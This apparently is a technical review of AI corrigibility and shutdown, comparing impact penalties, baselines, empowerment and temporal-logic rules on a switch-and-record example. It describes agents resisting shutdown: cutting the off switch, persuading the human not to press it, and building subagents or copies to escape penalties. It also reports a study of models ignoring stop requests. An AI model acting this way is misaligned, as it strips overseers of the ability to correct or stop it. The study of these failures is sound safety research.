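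| Record erased and switch cut (100) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent off (011 or 010) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

From the start, erasing leaves the states 110, 100 and 010 reachable, cutting leaves 101 and 100, and a press leaves only 011. None of these sets contains another, so inclusion rejects all three actions and can't rank them. Counting reachable states ranks cutting the switch below erasing the record, as we wanted, but it ranks the press last, so plain option preservation treats obeying the human as worse than disabling the switch. An AI that tried to keep as many states reachable as possible, and expected the human to press, would cut the switch first and end up with two reachable states instead of one.

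Even the correct part of the ranking is accidental, because it depends on how the record is divided. Suppose the record consists of two files, and the AI can erase either one or both at once. Erasing both still leaves three states, but cutting the switch now leaves four, since the AI can then erase neither file, either one, or both. Cutting the switch now ranks as less harmful than erasing the whole record, although only the number of files has changed.

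### What the size of a set measures

Economists have studied the same problem with menus. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that counting follows from three assumptions that look harmless:

1. Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
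3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

By the first assumption, $\{a\}$ and $\{c\}$ tie, so by the third, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,b\}$ also tie. Swapping one option at a time shows that any two sets of the same size tie. By the second assumption, $\{a,b\}$ ranks above $\{a\}$, and the third lets us add the same options to both without changing that ranking. Every set therefore ranks above the same set with one option removed. Since sets of the same size tie, a larger set always offers more freedom than a smaller one.

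Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend this rule. According to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004), they thought it so naive that at least one of the assumptions had to go. In their example, a train alone ties with a blue car alone, so by the third assumption a train and a red car tie with a blue car and a red car. Most people would say that the train and the red car offer more choice than the two cars, so Pattanaik and Xu blamed the third assumption.

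Foster traces the result to the first assumption instead. Weakening the other two allows only small variations, such as counting options only up to some limit or treating all sets as equal. Once we assume that it doesn't matter what a single option is, we can do little except count. In the switch-and-record example, this assumption makes being stuck with an AI nobody can stop equivalent to being stuck with one that is off.

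One remedy, which Pattanaik and Xu proposed later, is to count groups of similar options. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan 2012) summarises the proposal. If we group states by whether the AI is on or off, both groups are reachable from the start and after erasing the record, but only one is reachable after cutting the switch. This distinguishes erasing from cutting, as we wanted, and splitting the record into more files no longer affects the result. But a press also leaves only one group, so by this count obeying the human is still no better than cutting the switch.

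Grouping also ignores degrees of similarity. Van Hees tried using distances between options and found that several natural versions lead to contradictions. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, and a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already in the set. A set with only the one-week holiday ties with a set with only the four-week holiday. If we add the three-week holiday to each set, $\{1,3\}$ ranks above $\{3,4\}$, because three is further from one than from four. The two-week holiday is equally far from both of these sets, so adding it keeps the order, and $\{1,2,3\}$ ranks above $\{2,3,4\}$. But if we add the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second, $\{2,3,4\}$ ranks above $\{1,2,3\}$ by the same reasoning.

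### Flexibility before and after a decision

The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores what people want. Gekker and Piggins give the example of someone who likes steak best and has to choose between a menu with only steak and one with monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad. The longer menu ranks higher if we count the options, but the steak menu ranks higher if we judge each menu by its best item.

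Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, had already explained how a person could care about both the quality of the options and having several of them. The person chooses a menu now and an item from it later. A menu is at least as good as any part of it, and two menus combined may be better than each one separately. Kreps proved that, under suitable conditions, such a person chooses as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. With finitely many options, the value of a menu $M$ is

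$$V(M)=\sum_i \max_{x\in M} u_i(x),$$

where each $u_i$ scores the options according to one possible future taste, scaled by how much weight that taste gets. An extra option has value only if it would be the best one under some taste. Foster notes that a similar formula can reduce to counting when every possible preference order is equally likely. Counting states is therefore most appropriate when we know nothing about what the operators might want, which is rarely true.

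Kreps's model also shows why counting options gives the wrong answer about shutdown. Suppose the human may turn out to want the AI on or off, and each taste gives 1 to the outcome it favours and 0 to the other. The start is worth 2, because both outcomes are available. Cutting the switch or pressing it reduces this to 1. But once the human has decided to turn the AI off, only the second taste matters. The start is then worth 1, pressing the switch keeps the value at 1, and cutting it reduces the value to 0. Picking an item from a menu always rules out the other items, but this is no loss to someone who has chosen what they want. Jones and Ostroy similarly relate the value of flexibility to how much information the agent still expects to receive.

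Some people prefer to have fewer options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer commitment, like a dieter who picks a restaurant that serves no dessert. An operator who wants shutdown to be permanent has such a preference, and a rule that always protects options would work against it.

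A rule based on Kreps's model would have the AI keep options open until the human decides, then let the human use them up. To apply it, the AI would need to know what the human might want and when they have decided, and the graph contains neither. The AI would also have to leave the decision to the human. Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who becomes a teacher after a local chieftain puts pressure on her. Her other careers were still available, but the pressure distorted her preferences. An AI that talks its operator out of pressing the switch likewise distorts the operator's preferences without changing any option set.

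## Measuring lost options against a baseline

It makes more sense to compare the options left after an action with those there would have been otherwise than to count only the options left. Such a count makes obedience look destructive, because a shutdown leaves so few options. But if the human was going to press the switch anyway, an AI that lets it happen has taken no options away.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which they revised in 2019, turned this comparison into a penalty. They were not writing about corrigibility. They wanted to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because the shortest path across the room goes through it. At each step their agent receives

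$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a ban on irreversible actions, this allows an agent to make an omelette if the reward is high enough to pay for the eggs. Walking round the vase costs so little that the same penalty is enough to protect it.

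### Three baselines

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalized for every difference between the world now and the world when the agent was switched on. This works when the agent is the only source of change. When other things also cause change, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, so it has a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

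The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. It includes whatever other people would have done anyway, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with them. However, if the task is to prevent something, success moves the world away from the baseline. The agent can then reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then undoing its work, which is called offsetting.

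Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency*: the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent receives a penalty for each change once, when it makes the change, and reversing the change later does not cancel the penalty.

Comparing only the next states misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls off the end, the fall is already part of the baseline. The solution is to simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from then on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, and to compare these two "inaction rollouts". Turner and colleagues compare them at one later step. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later steps. If $V(s)$ is whatever we want to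 compare and $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction from $s$, they replace $V(s)$ with

$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V(s_k).$$

### Measures of deviation

The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With a discount factor $\gamma_r$ of 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. With $\gamma_r=1$ (no discounting), $R$ is the highest probability of ever getting to $y$. In a deterministic graph that is 1 if $y$ is in $\text{Reach}(x)$ and 0 if it is not.

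The simplest measure, unreachability, is reversibility turned into a number:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t)=1-R(s_t;s'_t).$$

Its weakness is that every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states. If $x$ is the actual state, $b$ is the baseline state and $N$ is the number of states, the measure is

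$$d_{RR}(x;b)=\frac1N\sum_{y}\max\big(0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\big).$$

Suppose there are two vases, which gives four states depending on which are broken. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so the penalty without discounting is 1/2. Breaking both puts three out of reach, so the penalty is 3/4.

Turner and colleagues compare goals instead of states. They take a set $\mathcal R$ of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the right one. If $V_r(s)$ is the most reward that the agent could get from state $s$ under reward function $r$, the attainable utility measure is

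$$d_{AU}(x;b)=\frac1m\sum_{r}\big|V_r(x)-V_r(b)\big|,$$

where the sum runs over the $m$ functions in $\mathcal R$.

Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises the agent for changing its ability to earn these rewards. It works even when the reward functions are random, because breaking equipment or getting stuck interferes with many goals. Five random functions were enough in one of their tests.

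The two measures also treat gains differently. Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility penalises any change, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that either measure can be set up to penalise only losses or all changes. On a deterministic graph, with the starting state as the baseline and no discounting, both versions of relative reachability give the same result, because the full set of reachable states never grows. With either inaction baseline, the actual state and the baseline state can lie on different branches of the graph, each leading to states that the other does not. Gains are then possible, and whether the measure penalises them matters a lot for corrigibility.

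### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of these choices on gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and updates it from experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. The researchers measured performance with a score that the agents never saw, scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score. The results therefore show each penalty at its best weight, which a designer without such a score might not find.

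In the Sushi world, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent has to get to a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, because the agent removed the dish to stop the person from eating it. Both inaction baselines fixed this. Unreachability avoided interference even with the starting state as the baseline, but only because the agent could never return to the exact starting state, so the penalty was the same whatever it did. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld.

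The Vase world rewards the agent for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back. When relative reachability was undiscounted and penalised only losses, the agent left the vase safely off the belt. Taking the vase off incurred no penalty because the agent could always put it back, so the agent had nothing to offset. Every penalty did well with the stepwise baseline.

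In the Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest path pushes it permanently into a corner. A slightly longer path pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box whichever way it pushes and can never restore the exact starting state. Both pushes therefore received the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter path. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

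### The off-switch test

In the off-switch test, the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent first disables a switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and attainable utility with the inaction baseline. They found that the agent disabled the switch when either measure penalised only losses, but not when it penalised any change. Undiscounted relative reachability with only losses penalised failed this test, although it had passed the Sushi, Vase and Box tests with the same baseline.

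The reason is that the baseline already contains the shutdown. If the agent does nothing, the episode ends, after which it can reach no states and earn no rewards. Compared with that, an agent that disables the switch gains options and loses none, so a penalty on losses is zero. If the penalty also counts gains, it becomes very large, because staying on changes nearly all the agent's options at once. Turner and colleagues had predicted this. They argued that the agent has to stay able to pursue the right objective, and that its designers also have to stay able to give it that objective.

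They then tested their design by changing one choice at a time. Most of their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world and used 30 random auxiliary reward functions. Every agent with a penalty avoided pushing a box into a corner and bumping into a person. They did less well on the other three tests:

| Design | Left the off switch alone | Avoided offsetting | Avoided interference |
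|---|---|---|---|
| Full method (stepwise baseline, any change counts, rollouts) | yes | yes | yes |
| Learned without a model, so without rollouts | no | yes | yes |
| Starting-state baseline | no | yes | no |
| Inaction baseline | yes | no | yes |
| Only losses count | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, only losses count) | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | yes | yes |

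The agent without rollouts failed because disabling the switch has a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which the agent is on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Waiting on the first step looks almost as good as disabling, since a planner maximizing that reward would disable the switch on the second. The penalty for disabling at once is therefore only 1. The real difference, between staying on forever and being off forever, is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 for the experiment's $\gamma$ of .996. With a rollout, the penalty includes this difference because the simulated agent keeps waiting and is shut down.

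The two sets of experiments gave different results for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent using it did not disable the switch, and they thought this was probably because disabling it was irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that an agent using the same baseline did disable the switch. The contrast between penalising losses and penalising any change was also absent in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. How the designer represents shutdown in the graph can therefore determine whether the agent resists it.

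Penalties on losses alone are still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for the reasons given above, but penalises only actions with negative effects. Judging by the off-switch tests, such a penalty is a poor choice for an agent that someone may need to turn off.

### The costs in the switch-and-record example

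The table shows the undiscounted relative reachability penalty in the switch-and-record example after one action by the AI and, where relevant, the human's response. The denominator is 8 because the definition averages over all eight states, including the two that nobody can reach.

| What happens | States lost | States gained | Cost if only losses count | Cost if any change counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
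| **Human would not have pressed (baseline 111)** | | | | |
| AI erases the record (110) | 3 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| AI cuts the switch (101) | 4 | 0 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| AI gets the human to press (011) | 5 | 0 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| **Human would have pressed (baseline 011)** | | | | |
| AI waits, human presses (011) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI erases the record, human presses (010) | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| AI cuts the switch, press fails (101) | 1 | 2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
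| AI talks the human out of pressing (111) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5/8 |

The baseline solves the problem we had when counting options. Shutdown gets the largest penalty if the AI causes it, but no penalty if the human had already decided on it. Soares and colleagues similarly required that an agent neither cause nor prevent a shutdown request.

If only losses count, though, cutting the switch is cheapest exactly when the human is about to use it. The cost falls from 4/8 to 1/8, the same as erasing the record, because there are so few options left to lose in the baseline. Counting gains raises it to 3/8. (In the gridworld the loss was zero because the episode simply ended. Here the off state is still a state, and cutting the switch makes it unreachable.)

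The last row of the table is more surprising because it shows a penalty for persuasion. None of the eight states records what the human believes, so persuasion has not affected the results until now. It does here because the baseline includes a prediction of what the human would have done if the AI had kept quiet. When gains are counted, the penalty for talking the human out of pressing is 5/8, more than for cutting the switch. Unfortunately, the penalty is the same if the AI truthfully tells the human that a backup is still running and the human decides not to press.

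All of these penalties depend on information that isn't in the graph. Someone has to say which action counts as doing nothing and predict how the human will respond to it. The penalties also depend on how finely we divide the states, and the average gives each state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning different weights from human feedback. Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure of impact probably can't be useful if it ignores human preferences.

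The penalty also only reduces the AI's reward, so the AI will still cut the switch if staying on earns it more than the penalty takes away. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 8 and the human was about to press the switch. The penalty for cutting the switch is then 1 unit of reward if only losses are counted, and 3 if gains are counted too. If staying on earns the AI 2 units, it cuts the switch only when gains aren't counted, but if staying on earns 5, it cuts the switch either way. Some designs avoid this trade-off by ranking the penalty strictly above the task.

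The weight can also be too high. Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by the total auxiliary reward available after waiting. In their gridworlds, an agent that ends the episode by reaching its goal therefore gets $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, so it never finishes the task if $\lambda$ is above 1. The usual advice is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that lowering the weight in fixed steps can take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

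Penalising gains can also discourage good behaviour. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job. We would want it to go ahead, but a penalty on any change gives it a reason not to.

### When doing nothing is a bad baseline

Both inaction baselines assume that it is safe for the agent to do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no added penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Lindner and colleagues add that even a baseline of inaction from the start fails if a human hands over control when the car is already moving.

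One answer is to choose a better default, such as following the road, but nobody knows how to define one that works for every task. Experts could write a safe policy for each task, though Lindner and colleagues note that this takes time and isn't always possible. On AXRP, Krakovna said that outside toy environments it isn't clear what "doing nothing" means.

A more promising default for corrigibility may be to hand every decision to the human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a version Kosoy proposed in 2021, which takes the expected performance of an agent that always delegates as its reference point. Kosoy used it to judge how well an agent performs, while the side-effects literature uses baselines to measure how much an agent changes its environment. If we used it for the second purpose, we would compare the AI in the car with a human driver instead of an empty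 seat. We would then have to predict what the human would do at every step, as well as whether they would press a switch.

Rollouts have a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that jumps. The simulated agent does nothing after the jump, so it never prepares to land, and the penalty includes a fall that would not happen. The problem is worse in chaotic environments, where almost any action eventually changes almost everything. A penalty weight high enough to prevent real harm may then stop the agent from acting at all.

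We sometimes want an agent to offset the effects of its actions. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Krakovna and several colleagues proposed in 2020 to allow all offsetting and to keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so it has no reason to put the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid shutdown. Solving a problem with side effects in this way can therefore make an agent less corrigible.

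That 2020 proposal also replaced relative reachability with a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. A review, *Low impact agency* (2023), says the two are equivalent in deterministic environments. *All's Well That Ends Well*, a 2022 workshop paper, instead proposes a penalty based on the distance between states, and proves that the penalty's size depends only on the agent's final impact. An agent that opens a door and closes it again should therefore end up with no penalty for the door.

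Researchers have made some progress in applying these measures to larger environments. Relative reachability needs a reachability value for every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version isn't practical beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility needs only one value function for each auxiliary reward. Turner's 2022 dissertation reports that attainable utility produced cautious, option-preserving behaviour in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules.

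### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of how much an agent controls its environment. It is the largest possible mutual information, in bits, between the agent's actions and the state that follows, meaning how much the actions can determine about that state. In a deterministic graph, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. An agent that tried to maximise empowerment would avoid breaking things, but it would also take the sushi.

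Penalising a fall in empowerment relative to a baseline should avoid the interference, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty can't detect swaps. If the agent destroys the sushi and puts a vase in its place, it may control as many states as before, just different ones. The same thing happens in our example if the AI erases the record just before a shutdown. Only one state is reachable afterwards, with or without the record, so empowerment is 0 bits either way and the erasure incurs no penalty. Relative reachability penalises it by at least 1/8. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

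We could measure the human's empowerment instead. At the start, the human can bring about two outcomes in one step, by pressing the switch or leaving it alone, so their empowerment is 1 bit. Erasing the record doesn't change this, while cutting the switch or pressing it reduces empowerment, here to 0, the same pattern as when we grouped states by whether the AI is on or off. If the human was about to press the switch, the baseline is also 0, so cutting the switch counts as no loss.

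Recent work has given better reasons to care about human empowerment and found more problems with it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions and over a long enough horizon, an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment guarantees them a minimum average reward across the goals they might have. Because this is an average, the person may still get a low reward for the goal they actually have. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one user can reduce a bystander's empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that the standard definition ignores people's limited rationality and whether they achieve their goals, and gives no way to combine the power of several people. It proposes a measure based on a model of human behaviour. Such a model can include what people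 know about the AI, which the state graph leaves out, but the measure is only as accurate as the model.

### Letting something else act

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a more serious objection in 2020. These penalties measure what the agent itself could do, so the agent might keep that constant while something else does the work. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* sets this out in a gridworld where a robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button and pays a penalty whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. With the stepwise baseline, the robot can escape the penalty in three steps:

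1. It builds a second robot without moving any further from the red button. Its own ability to reach the button stays the same, so it pays nothing.
2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants. This also leaves its own ability unchanged.
3. It turns the second robot on and does nothing from then on. An agent that does nothing always matches its stepwise baseline, so it never pays again.

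Inaction rollouts make this harder. The first robot does nothing in both the simulation and reality, so the second robot can't behave well in one and badly in the other. According to Armstrong, the comparison then works much like the ordinary inaction baseline.

Under that baseline, the result depends on whether the penalty counts gains or losses. A penalty on losses still works. For example, it stops the robot from giving its own legs to an independent helper, because the robot could then no longer get to the red button. A penalty on gains is much weaker. The first robot has to take a long detour to avoid getting too close to the red button, but the second can walk past it, because only the first robot's ability counts. In effect, the penalty bans pressing the button rather than being able to press it. In *Subagents and impact measures*, a short summary of the results, Armstrong concludes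 that this undermines attainable utility much more than relative reachability, since attainable utility was supposed to limit the agent's power.

This is a problem for corrigibility, because penalising gains is what stopped agents from disabling the off switch. Suppose an AI expects a shutdown, starts a copy of itself on another machine and then waits. When the human presses the switch, the original turns off and has the same options as in the baseline, but the copy keeps working. Soares and colleagues ruled this out separately, by requiring that anything the agent builds also obey shutdown commands.

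Armstrong argues that to include the second robot's options in the penalty, we would first have to identify it as an agent. A boulder rolling past the red button could replace the robot in the example, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. The same is true of a robot with a fixed program, so the graph has no edges on which it behaves differently.

The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so even without a helper, the agent can reduce it by limiting its own later actions. For example, if the agent can make itself unable to turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it.

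Armstrong worked out these cases by reasoning about small gridworlds with a single auxiliary reward. With 30 random rewards, an agent would have to keep 30 different abilities close to the baseline at once, which is much harder. Armstrong replies that a more capable agent would also have many more ways to do this, and that building a subagent is worthwhile as long as it lowers the penalty, even if not to zero.

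## Absorbing states and shutdown

An absorbing state is one that no action leaves. The switch-and-record example has three. The agent is off in 011 and 010, while in 100 it is on, with the switch cut and the record gone. An operator wants the off states to stay reachable and the agent never to enter 100. Without labels, though, all three look the same, because waiting and pressing both lead back to the state they started from. We can't tell a completed shutdown from an AI that nobody can stop by the shape of the graph around these states, so someone has to label which states count as off.

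A trap can also contain more than one state. After cutting the switch, the AI can still erase the record, so 101 is not absorbing, but no path leads out of the pair 101 and 100. A check for absorbing states alone would not detect the problem until the record was gone too.

### Why a permanent shutdown breaks reversibility

The only state reachable from an absorbing state is itself, so a permanent off state has no path back to the start. If the agent can reach such a state, AG EF start is false, so full reversibility is possible only for an AI that nobody can turn off permanently. More generally, AG EF $p$ can hold only if $p$ is true in every absorbing state that the system can reach.

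A designer can exempt the off states by requiring that every reachable state either is off or has a path back to the start. In temporal logic this is AG (off or EF start). It permits the press but still forbids erasing the record. A looser version, AG EF (start or off), requires only that the agent can always reach the start or an off state. If the start has a path to an off state, the looser version reduces to AG EF off, because any path back to the start can continue to shutdown.

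The other solution is to let the human restart the agent, with edges from 011 to 111 and from 010 to 110. This may be closer to what correction means in practice. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that changing an agent's goal can be seen as shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent. The restart must be the human's action, since a shutdown that the AI can reverse by itself barely counts as one. So the off state needs to be absorbing only for the AI's actions.

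The table shows which actions each rule permits from the starting state.

| Rule | Erase the record | Cut the switch | Press the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start can always be reached | no | no | no |
| The same, with off states exempt | no | no | yes |
| The same, with a restart by the human | no | no | yes |
| Shutdown can always be reached (AG EF off) | yes | no | yes |

### What AG EF off covers

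Only AG EF off gives the result we wanted for all three actions. It requires just the label "off", with no weights, baseline or prediction of what the human will do.

However, this rule has no deadline, so an AI that could repair the switch but never does still satisfies it. We can close this loophole with the temporal operator X, which means "at the next step". The rule AG EX off requires that one step is always enough to reach an off state. With a repair action in the graph, 101 violates this rule, because the AI would have to repair the switch before the human could press it. Real shutdowns usually take more than one step, so the AI's operator would have to choose how many steps to allow.

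Neither version forbids the AI to turn itself off or to trick the human into pressing the switch, since both actions lead to an off state. The rules therefore cover part of the second requirement by Soares and colleagues (do not prevent the shutdown request) and none of the third (do not cause it). They also don't specify who may press the switch, so AG EF off can hold whether the switch is in a locked room or within reach of any passer-by.

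### Having a stop action and using it

In the example, pressing an intact switch shuts the AI down whatever it wants, but many real agents have to carry out the shutdown themselves. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests at ten points in recorded work sessions and asked seven language models to respond. At each point the model could stop, postpone, refuse or check the request's digital signature, so every model always had an edge to "off".

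The models still behaved differently. Over 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which the stop request was hidden in a file or query result, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results for tasks at a computer's command line:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request (of 32) |
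|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Doubts about the sender explain only part of the non-compliance. In recorded conversations with software developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. In one case, Kimi treated a token-budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry. Most of the non-compliant responses on benchmark tasks just issued the next command, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

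### What most reward functions favour

The graph can't settle what an agent will do, but it may make some behaviour more likely. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are best under most reward functions. They measured an agent's power at a state $s$ by how much reward it could get from there on average, over a range of possible goals:

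$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being at $s$, which the agent can't influence. The fraction turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off has no choice, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. In 101, the AI can keep the record or erase it, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

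Now suppose the human will press the switch after the AI's next move. The AI can end up in 011 by waiting, in 010 by erasing, or in either 101 or 100 by cutting the switch. If it cares mostly about the long run, it makes the move that leads to the best of these four states. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so cutting the switch is optimal half the time, while waiting and erasing are each optimal a quarter of the time.

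The general argument works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes a patient agent prefer to be off, swapping the off state's reward with that of any state where the agent could stay while on makes it prefer to stay on. With three such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has three variants that do not. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* turns this into a scaling law, under which a set of options that contains three separate copies of a smaller set is optimal for at least three quarters of the variants of any reward function. When an agent has trillions of options while on and few while off, nearly all variants favour staying on.

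However, this is a count of reward functions, and training doesn't pick reward functions at random. Thorstad criticises a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which applies the swap to trained agents. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that did well in training, with no constraint on the rewards of states it never visited. Thorstad argues that a model trained not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake just because it has never seen one. This seems to me a fair criticism of equal likelihood, though the graph may still matter when training puts little constraint on the reward for shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extended the theory to agents that do not choose optimally.

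### Three destinations and one correction

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, applied the same reasoning to correction in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, later renamed *A Certain Formalization of Corrigibility Is VNM-Incoherent*. In the post's example, an agent has ten steps, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. It starts at B, one of three places, A, B and C. On its first move it can go left, go right, do nothing or disable the human's means of correcting it. If it disables correction, it can move freely between the three places until the end. After any other first move, the human installs a new policy that takes it to A.

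The agent is weakly corrigible to the new policy if at least one of its optimal policies does not disable correction. It is strictly corrigible if none of its optimal policies disables correction.

Suppose the reward can depend on whether the human corrected the agent. There are then four possible endings: A with a correction, and A, B or C without one. Strict corrigibility requires the corrected ending to have the highest reward. This holds in six of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the endings, so at most 1/4 of the variants of any reward function make accepting correction the best choice. With $n$ places instead of three, the limit is $1/(n+1)$.

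If the reward depends only on the place, the agent compares three endings. When their rewards all differ, A is best in 1/3 of the orderings. Even when A is best, the agent is only weakly corrigible, because it can disable correction and walk to A by itself. The correction also achieves very little, since the agent accepts it only if A was already the best place.

An operator wants to be able to send the agent anywhere, so it should accept new policies that lead to A, to B or to C. If only the place matters, strict corrigibility to A requires

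$$R(A)>\max\big(R(A),R(B),R(C)\big),$$

which is impossible, because no number is larger than itself. Weak corrigibility to all three policies requires all three rewards to be equal, and then every policy is optimal and the agent has no reason to do anything in particular.

If the reward can depend on correction, we can give every corrected final state a higher reward than every uncorrected one. The agent is then strictly corrigible to all three policies. But in a world where the human would leave it alone unless manipulated, the same agent will manipulate the human into correcting it, because it ranks final states the same way whatever the human intends. The "VNM" in the title refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms describe an agent with one consistent ranking of gambles over outcomes. Soares and colleagues had found a similar problem with the reward for shutting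 down, which could be too low or too high.

One commenter suggested giving the agent extra reward when the human corrects it, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the correction. Turner agreed that this removes the incentive to manipulate but pointed out that manipulation remains weakly optimal, so the agent may still do it. Thorstad objects to arguments like these on different grounds, noting that a dog may prefer eating something to dropping it and still prefer to drop it once told to. We could record in each state whether the human has asked for shutdown, and reward the agent for being off only after a request. The agent would then comply, but it would still have a reason to prevent the request if running without one brought more reward, or to provoke it if shutdown brought more.

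Turner also considered a reward that depends on the whole history of actions. It mostly solves the example by ruling out policies that disable correction, but Turner called it "hacky" because it just picks out the bad action. This reward is a graph rule written as a reward, because it has the same effect as deleting the "disable" edge.

The analysis has several limits, most of which Turner flagged:

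- It covers one small environment with a reward at the final step. Turner did not analyse rewards added up over all ten steps.
- The agent simply assumes that it must follow the new policy after a correction, which avoids the question of how an agent should model changes to itself.
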